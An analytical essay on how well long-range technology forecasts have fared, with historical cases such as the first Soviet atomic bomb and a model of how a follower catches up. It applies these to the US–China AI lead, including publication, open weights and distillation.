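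Scenario writers describe several contrasting futures. They choose the uncertainties that matter most, vary how these turn out from one scenario to the next, and check whether a plan would work in every scenario. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are a recent example. The aim is usually to prepare people for surprises. Most scenarios are given no probability, so nobody can say afterwards whether they were right. Readers tend to find a detailed scenario convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely. A scenario with five steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, has only a 17% chance of happening in full.

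Forecasts in tournaments have to be more precise. The organiser writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, and forecasters give probabilities that they can update until the question closes. The organiser then scores the forecasts, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used scores like these to find "superforecasters", people who repeatedly did better than others.

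Long-range forecasts are harder to score because their answers take years to arrive. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that most questions in Tetlock's best-known tournament looked only one to six months ahead. In an earlier project, Tetlock had asked experts about events up to 25 years away, but few forecasts beyond five years had come due when he published the results in 2005. Accuracy fell towards chance over the first five years, though less steeply than Muehlhauser had expected from how people cite the finding. In longer-range results that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2023, specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than well-informed generalists, but did no better on changes to national borders.

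### How often old forecasts came true

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "okay", which required the innovation to have appeared.

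The panel judged about 45% of the 1967 forecasts correct. The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated. The panel judged about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, a trend that continued.

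According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than this result justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. That sentence is ambiguous, and they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they presumably gave the main 100 innovations at least that probability, but they were right only 45% of the time.

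An older study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), had reached a similar result. Fewer than half of the American predictions he collected had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical experts were hardly more accurate than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a problem for forecasts of national power, because power depends on those effects.

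The best results come from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They extracted 81 predictions about military technology in 2020, mostly for land warfare, from five works written in the 1990s, including an army study and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions, each only in fields they knew. A prediction scored 1 if it was entirely true and 0 if it was not true at all, with partial credit between. A technology counted as available if it was a working system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use at least experimentally.

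The average score was 0.76. On a more generous count, 81% of the predictions were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising. As in Albright's study, information technology did best:

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
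| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

Several choices probably raised the scores. Kott and Perconti left out predictions too vague to assess and did not count important technologies that the forecasters missed. Some of the 81 statements said that a weapon would not exist, which is often easy to predict correctly. One predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while another predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship. Both researchers worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful. Other choices made the test stricter. The researchers turned phrases such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" into plain predictions, and published in 2018, so anything that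 first appeared in 2019 or 2020 came too late to count.

The paper compares its result with one from medicine. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin for each prediction would do at least as well about one time in 20.

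### Predicting whether and predicting when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much stricter test. Each forecast they assessed named a year, and it passed only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after that year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 passed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did.

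The scoring rules explain much of the contrast with Kott and Perconti's results. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and the vehicle appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the vehicle existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because 2005 is outside their window of mid-2012 to mid-2027.

| Study | Forecasts | Test | Passed |
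|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions of 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled by 1976 | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of at least "okay" | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events 11 or more years away | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | At least half true | 81% |

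Fye and colleagues also examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Expert panels produced the most forecasts whose events later happened, while quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation predicted dates most accurately. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. Dates matter most for forecasting a lead, because if two countries will both eventually build a weapon, knowing that it is possible doesn't help predict which will have it first or how long its lead will last.

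A forecast can correctly predict an event but get its timing wrong. In 2018 the *State of AI Report*, a yearly survey published by an investment firm, predicted that within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report marked this prediction wrong in 2019, but in May 2020 the United States restricted Taiwan's largest chipmaker from supplying Huawei.

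### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser looked for good evidence on forecasts ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from what he found. This criticism covers all the main studies above except Wise's. He found similar problems even with a follow-up to Fye's study that he had commissioned.

Vague wording is the most common problem in scoring forecasts. A 1964 forecast expected a central data store with "wide access" sometime between 1971 and 1991. The early internet fulfilled the forecast if wide access means thousands of people, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. By contrast, a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million in 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the error is easy to measure. Claims about national leads are often closer to the vague kind. In 2021, for example, the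 former Pentagon official Nicolas Chaillan warned that America would have no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years.

Even when the wording is precise, a success rate means little if nobody knows how hard the predictions were. When Luu scored several well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions*, the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mainly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. A fair test would compare each forecast with a simple alternative made at the same time, such as extending the existing trend. Muehlhauser found this was rarely possible, and he was not convinced by the random-guess comparison that Fye and colleagues used.

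Forecasters tend to report higher accuracy when they grade themselves. The futurist Hines recalls rates of about 67% for himself and his colleagues and 78% claimed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, both much higher than Albright's figure. The journalists who praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 had picked a forecaster already known to have done well. Many long-range forecasters have never been scored because the people who paid for their work never planned to check it, which also gave the forecasters little reason to be careful.

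### The recent record on AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, found in 2025 that both superforecasters and specialists had predicted too little progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

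The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports answers from November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert thought the best score on the test's hard section would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three.

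Some of the panel's forecasts run to 2040 and can't be checked for years. Until then, repeated surveys can show whether forecasters are changing their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the first such update, to a question the panel answered in the summer of 2025. Forecasters also disagree a lot, which median forecasts don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

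The great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies have predicted. The benchmark record suggests that the panel is too cautious but does not show that the company heads are right, because test scores can rise much faster than practical usefulness.

Survey wording has also caused problems. One early question asked panel members what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome, then corrected the report after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected. A forecaster who was certain of rapid progress might still have expected only 60% of the panel to describe it that way.

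### Why a lead is harder to forecast than a technology

A lead in time is the difference between two dates, and a forecaster can be wrong about both. Suppose that an analyst predicts American firms will reach some milestone in January 2032 and Chinese firms in August 2032, a lead of seven months. If each date has a typical error (standard deviation) of s years, the typical error of the lead is

error of the lead = s × √(2(1 − r))

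Here r is the correlation between the two errors. It is 1 if both dates are always wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so the errors cancel out completely, and 0 if knowing one error doesn't help predict the other.

If each of the two forecasts has a typical error of three years, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error of the predicted lead is 3 × √0.2, or 1.34 years. That is about 16 months, more than twice the predicted lead itself. If the errors follow a bell curve, Chinese firms have a one in three chance of getting there first.

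| Correlation of the errors | Typical error of the lead | Chance that the predicted follower arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 months | 45% |
| 0.5 | 36 months | 42% |
| 0.9 | 16 months | 33% |
| 0.98 | 7 months | 17% |
| 0.99 | 5 months | 8% |

If the errors in the two dates have a correlation above 0.5, the lead has a smaller error in months than either date. The lead is still harder to forecast because its error is so large relative to its length. An error of three years would be tolerable for a milestone 20 years away, but too large for forecasting a seven-month lead unless almost all of it cancelled out between the two dates.

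A typical error of three years may also be too optimistic. The forecasting project TechCast checked its own ten-year forecasts and reported average errors of one to three years. But results from Fye and colleagues suggest that only 38% of ten-year forecasts fall within three years of the right date. If the errors follow a bell curve, the typical error is about six years. At a correlation of 0.9, this would double the error in the forecast lead to 32 months.

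Forecast errors for two countries should be highly correlated when both countries depend on the same discoveries. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a strong one by January 2025. A forecaster who failed to foresee the technique would have underestimated progress in both countries, but the predicted lead would still have been roughly right. Spillover also correlates the errors, because a follower that copies the leader is delayed when the leader is. A mistake about how hard a benchmark is would also affect the predicted dates for both countries.

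Anything that mainly affects one country lowers the correlation between forecast errors for the two countries. Export controls do this, and so would a war over Taiwan, since China is more exposed to a loss of chip supply. Better secrecy at American firms would also lower it, because Chinese progress would depend more on Chinese research. Military programmes probably have lower correlations than AI models because countries hide their methods and often choose different designs. In the missile gap, almost no error could cancel out, because American officials knew how many missiles their own side had and were wrong only about the Soviets. They were also wrong only about the Soviets when they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb several years later than it came.

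The errors in the two countries' forecast dates can also differ in size, usually because forecasters know less about one country. If the errors are a and b years and their correlation is r, the error in the lead is √(a² + b² − 2rab) years. For example, if the American date is uncertain by three years, the Chinese date by four, and the correlation is 0.9, the lead is uncertain by 22 months. Even with a correlation of 1, it would be uncertain by 12 months.

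Forecasters can project the lag itself instead of subtracting one uncertain date from another. Epoch AI's measured lag has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023. If the two countries' progress had varied independently by years, the lag would have varied far more, so their progress has probably been very highly correlated over this short period. A sensible forecast for next year is therefore about seven months, as before. But forecasters can't use extrapolation to predict a change in the conditions that have kept the lag short, which is usually what people are asking about when they ask whether a lead will last.

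### Scored forecasts of the gap between the United States and China

In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* The 136 people who answered gave it an 83% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as "yes" a year later. *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024) opened on 11 January 2024. Its 37 forecasters gave an 81% chance, and it resolved as "yes" on 15 February.

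Both crowds were right, but the results are weak evidence of how long the lead was. In February 2024 the best Chinese models still trailed the 11-month-old GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so the second question must have used a looser definition of "frontier" than matching the best model. Metaculus gave the crowd a score of only 2.0, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The score was apparently so low because Metaculus averages scores over a question's planned life, and this question was answered after only 35 days of almost three years.

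Another question, *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023), did ask for a date. It compared models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The forecast from 64 people was 26 May 2025. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index about a year before that, but the index is a different measure from MMLU. Metaculus cancelled the question in September 2025 without an answer, so nobody received a score.

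The *State of AI Report* predicted in October 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard within a year. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) more loosely predicted that a Chinese laboratory would top "a global leaderboard". In July 2026, before grading the prediction, the publisher set a strict standard in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, requiring a result that covered broad ability rather than a narrow task and survived routine updates. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) then counted the prediction as correct because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web development leaderboard. It acknowledged that this was a lead on one task leaderboard, not overall supremacy.

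The prediction failed by the July standard but arguably succeeded by its original wording, which listed Arena as an example of a major leaderboard without saying which of Arena's boards would count. Regrading it would barely change the publisher's record of 33 fully correct predictions out of 69 since 2018, or 48%. But anyone who wanted to know whether China would take the lead in AI would get opposite answers depending on which standard was used.

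Recorded Future's forecast for 2030 has more than three years left to run, but forecasts of specific Chinese milestones can be checked sooner. In 2026 Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, estimated a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. The best Chinese score was 145.28 at the end of 2025. If it rose by 14 points a year, as the frontier does, it would pass 160 in January 2027, about two months before the deadline. Sentinel agreed that existing trends pointed that way, but worried that China might not have enough chips. A mistake about China's chip supply would affect forecasts of China's progress but not of its rivals'. Metaculus is running a separate tournament on the subject, *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), which is due to close in January 2033.

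In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters also estimated when an open-source model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Their average answer was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. A bell curve of the same width would have a standard deviation of a little over seven months. So for an event they expected within nine months, experienced forecasters' uncertainty about the date was about as large as the average lag between American and Chinese models.

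## How fast followers catch up

Forecasters can estimate how long a lead will last by looking at how long earlier leads lasted. Followers have taken anywhere from months to decades to catch up.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Jet aircraft (first flight) | Germany, August 1939 | Britain, May 1941 | 21 months |
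| Hydrogen bomb (first test) | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb (first test) | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads (in service) | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft (in service) | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |
| Modern fighter engine (in service) | United States, mid-1970s | China, about 2010 | About 35 years |
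| Extreme ultraviolet lithography (in chip factories) | Netherlands, about 2019 | China, not yet | At least 7 years |

The length of these leads depends on what counts as catching up. The American hydrogen device of 1952 was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. If that counts, the American lead lasted nine months. In November 1955 the Soviets dropped a more advanced bomb from an aircraft, six months before the United States dropped a hydrogen bomb. The American lead in atomic bombs lasted at least four years. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, notes that the Soviets had only a handful of usable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. By then the United States had more than a thousand.

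Where the lead was short, the follower was usually already working on the technology when the leader succeeded. Both superpowers had announced satellite plans in 1955, and the British engineer Frank Whittle had applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930. Several of these leads also ended as soon as the follower achieved a single flight or explosion. The long leads are mostly in products that factories must make repeatedly to a very high standard. A fighter engine's turbine blades, for example, work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. This fits the Gillis' argument that complex weapons have become harder to copy.

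Scientific knowledge alone did not shorten the long leads. Lockheed's engineers designed the first stealth aircraft using equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in Moscow in 1962. Priorities and money mattered too. China could not have afforded a stealth fighter in 1983, so its 34-year lag partly reflects the time its economy needed to grow.

Lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, could produce another very long lead. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and under American pressure the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype but had not yet made a working chip with it. It also reported that people close to the project considered 2030 a realistic date for the first working chips. If they are right, the lead will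 have lasted 11 years. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that dominated lithography in the early 1990s, never brought such a machine to market.

Eight well-known cases do not give a reliable average, but they suggest why Chinese AI firms might be months behind in models while Chinese chipmakers are years behind. Models are software, but making advanced chips requires the kind of machinery that has produced some of the longest leads.

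### The forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and much of its foreign and military policy depended on how long that would last. General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. According to the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the War Department in September that the Soviets would need 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 if they worked in complete secrecy. President Truman apparently thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, according to War on the Rocks.

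Many scientists expected a Soviet bomb sooner. Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress it might take six years, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that it would take five. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, was closest. Time's *World War III Preview* reported that he thought three years might be enough. But in 1948 Arthur Compton, who had directed the laboratory that built the first reactor, said he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

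The official forecasts came from the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how they changed:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
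| What happened | 29 August 1949 | |

The analysts had almost no evidence in 1946. As they collected more, their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. One report must have encouraged them to expect a late date. The July 1948 memo to Truman, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress a year earlier.

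In a note accompanying the 1 July 1949 estimate, a State Department official wrote that reliable intelligence now supported what had previously been educated guesses. This intelligence included proof that the Soviets were making large amounts of heavy water, which one type of reactor uses to produce plutonium. If they relied on that type alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The other type needs very pure graphite, and the officials had not heard even weak rumours that the Soviets were making any, though they did not rule it out. In fact, a graphite reactor in the Urals had been running for about a year, and it supplied the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

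On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test. CIA analysts had been so cut off from scientific intelligence that on 20 September, while other officials were confirming the explosion, they circulated a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was apparently counting from the agency's earliest possible date, about ten months after the test, rather than its most probable date, nearly four years after.

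The error came mainly from underestimating how much uranium the Soviets could get. Groves had quietly bought up most of the world's known supply, and the analysts concluded from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviets had too little left. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2% uranium, while the best ore the Americans controlled contained at least 50%. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that uranium is too abundant in low-grade ore for anyone to control it in the long run. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence knew nothing about. Uranium captured in Germany also let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year sooner, according to the head of their programme.

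The CIA had evidence that the Soviet uranium supply was larger than it estimated. An engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of exceptionally pure calcium a month, when total American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no known use on this scale except to extract uranium metal. Shipping papers later showed that three railway wagons of it had left for a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures. The analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But this conflicted with their geological estimate of Soviet reserves, which they trusted more.

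Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, but the Soviets took almost exactly as long as the Americans to get from a first small reactor to a bomb test. In June 1947 the analysts made a worst-case calculation, which assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage of America's first small reactor, of December 1942, and would continue at the American pace. This gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets had actually started a similar reactor in December 1946, and they tested a bomb 32 months later, compared with 31 months for the Americans. The worst case was wrong by only five months, because the analysts assumed too late a date for the Soviet reactor. Their forecast would have been far better if they had treated the worst case as the most likely one.

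Spillover helped the Soviets keep up that pace despite a ruined economy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project, had passed them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and they largely copied it. Burr estimates that spying saved them a year or two. Until at least July 1950, the CIA did not think the spying had helped them. The Soviets also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, so they did not have to worry, as the Americans had, that the effort might be wasted.

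Gordin emphasises Stalin's role. The obstacles Groves expected were real, and shortages of uranium and industrial equipment slowed the Soviet bomb project most. But Stalin could overcome them by imposing enormous sacrifices on a poor country. Officials who later predicted a missile gap made the opposite mistake by assuming the Soviet government wanted more missiles than it did.

People with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb. Groves knew how much uranium he controlled and how hard the industrial work had been, so he overestimated how much those obstacles would slow the Soviets. Vague wording also made the forecasters seem to agree more than they did. Some meant the first test and others a usable stockpile, and many kept repeating "five years" as time passed. Gordin warns that forecasters can give the same number for very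 different reasons.

### A model of catching up

Forecasters in the 1940s had no way to calculate how much spillover would speed up a follower. Gan offers one in the model that he published in November 2026. The follower advances partly through its own research, at a speed a, and partly through spillover. Spillover closes a fixed share d of the capability gap G each month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and fades as it gets close:

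follower's speed = a + dG

Suppose that the leader stops. The gap then shrinks at the follower's full speed, a + dG, which is the same as d times (G + a/d). The quantity G + a/d therefore loses the same percentage in every month, like a radioactive sample. It starts at G + a/d and has fallen to a/d when the gap is zero. Dividing the first by the second gives 1 + dG/a, the factor by which it has to fall. Anything that shrinks at a continuous rate d takes ln(1 + u)/d months to fall by a factor of 1 + u, so

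catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = dG/a

The ratio u compares spillover with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its calendar lag was G/(a + dG), the time it would have needed to cross the gap at full speed. Catch-up time is longer than this because the follower slows down on the way:

catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

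In Gan's main case, the lag is six months and catch-up takes 12, twice as long. This requires spillover to contribute about 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research at the start (u), or about 80% of its progress. Spillover must also close the remaining gap at a rate of about 13% a month (d). If the gap is 100 points, the follower starts out gaining 16.7 points a month, of which only 3.4 come from its own research.

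| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's monthly gain | Part due to spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. If it depended less on spillover, it would catch up sooner from the same lag. In a fuller version of the model, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research, Gan keeps the lag at six months and varies the share of the follower's progress that comes from spillover. Catch-up takes 12 months when that share is 81%, 7.6 months when it is 41%, and six months when it is zero.

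A leader that keeps moving at a steady speed v adds v points to the gap each month, while the follower removes a + dG. The gap stops changing when these are equal, at

G = (v − a) / d

If v is greater than a, the follower never catches up. But the gap does not grow for ever either, because a wider gap brings more spillover. The same values of a and d give these results, starting from a gap of 100 points:

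| Leader's monthly gain | Where the gap settles | Calendar lag there | Catch-up time there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 points | 225 points | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| 16.7 points | 100 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5 points | 12 points | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 3 points | The follower overtakes after about 27 months | | |

Doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the gap but adds less than a month to the lag. With these values, the lag would approach but never exceed 7.5 months (1/d) as the leader's speed increased. A country can therefore stay ahead permanently even if its lead stops growing, and even if the lag is very short, as it would be for a leader gaining 5 points a month.

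Chinese firms have matched each American model within months, but their average lag has been about seven months since 2023 because American firms kept releasing better models. This bears on a common argument that AI leads are not worth having because they disappear so quickly. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that lasts only months. These percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, and Abiri also treats a short lead as a temporary one. Whether a permanent seven-month lead is worth the loss of safety rules is a separate question, and he may well be right that it isn't.

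Nobody has measured the inputs to Gan's model. He took the lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgements the AI Futures Project made for a scenario, then calculated how much spillover would make them consistent. The scenario begins at a future point when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, so even an accurate measurement of spillover today might not apply. The result also depends heavily on the lag. If catch-up still took 12 months, spillover would account for 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

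The form of the equation is also an assumption. It makes spillover greatest when the follower is furthest behind, but a country that is very far behind may lack the engineers or equipment to use what it learns, as the long lead in fighter engines suggests. The model also assumes that only the follower learns from its rival. In 1941 Britain, whose bomb research was then ahead, showed American scientists how a uranium bomb could work, and the United States overtook Britain soon afterwards.

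### When a follower gives up

Gan's follower keeps going however far behind it is, but economists who study patent races have worked out when a follower would do better to quit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that when only the winner gets a prize, even a tiny lead can end the contest if the firms can see each other's progress and the follower cannot overtake the leader.

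Suppose two equally fast firms want a patent worth $100 million, and a month of research costs each of them $8 million. One needs 10 more months and the other needs 11. The leader will finish first and make $20 million after costs. The follower would have spent $80 million by then and would get nothing, so it should stop at once, even if it were only one day behind. Once it stops, the leader has no rival and can slow down.

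The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. It might secretly hire a second team and get ahead before the leader finds out. Success may also depend partly on luck. If the leader has a 10% chance of making the crucial discovery in any month and the follower has an 8% chance, the follower will make it first more than 40% of the time. The follower then has good reason to continue, and the leader has reason to hurry. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) later found that in such races the leader tends to work harder than the follower, and that both work harder when the gap is small.

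These models explain some national races better than others. After American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, coming second was worth little, and the Soviets cancelled their landing programme a few years later. But being the second country to have an atomic bomb was worth a great deal, because the bomb could deter an attack by the first. The Soviets therefore had no reason to quit in 1945, although they knew they were years behind.

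AI seems closer to the bomb in this respect. Chinese developers can sell models that are slightly worse but much cheaper, and Chinese factories and armed forces benefit from them whether or not American models are better. A follower could also leapfrog the leader, since firms keep much of their research secret and nobody knows which method will work next. A small American lead is therefore unlikely to make China give up, unless its government comes to believe that the first country to reach some level of AI will get all the benefits.

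### How knowledge and chips reach Chinese developers

Gan's *d* combines all the ways a leader's knowledge reaches a follower. In AI these include publication, open weights, distillation, staff moves and theft. Chips that get past export controls instead raise *a*, the speed of the follower's own research.

Publication is the oldest way for followers to learn from leaders and among the hardest to stop, since one group's secrecy achieves little if others publish. Ord describes how Szilard tried to prevent publication in 1939. After a German chemist published the discovery of nuclear fission, three other scientists independently realized within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard asked them to keep quiet, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway.

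American AI firms now publish much less about their best methods, with mixed results. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model that November, then published the finished model and described how it was trained in January 2025. Knowing that such a model was possible must have helped, as it did with the atomic bomb. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. That is nearly as long as China's lag, so such delays could matter if other leading laboratories adopted them.

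China now learns little from American open weights, because the best open models have been Chinese since late 2024. American firms increasingly benefit from Chinese open models instead. The two open models that OpenAI published in August 2025 were its first open-weight language models since 2019, and were weaker than its best closed ones. The US government could restrict American open models, but the January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights exempted open ones. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, and in July it published a plan that encouraged American firms to release open models.

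Distillation has caused the most argument. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much any model improved.

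In an experiment reported in January 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with independent training by training the same medium-sized Qwen model both ways and testing each version on a difficult American mathematics contest. The version that learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, solved 47% of the problems. The version that learned from worked answers by R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, solved 73%, still short of R1's own 80%. Distillation was cheaper and more effective than independent training at that size. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, so the millions of exchanges that Anthropic counted could be enough to improve a model noticeably.

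Firms can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, hiding the model's reasoning, and looking for accounts that send unusually many similar questions. A blocked customer can return through a reseller or a new account, which is partly why American firms have begun to share what they find. These measures can't stop all distillation while anyone can pay to use the model. A company could prevent almost all of it by keeping the model internal, but would then earn nothing from selling access.

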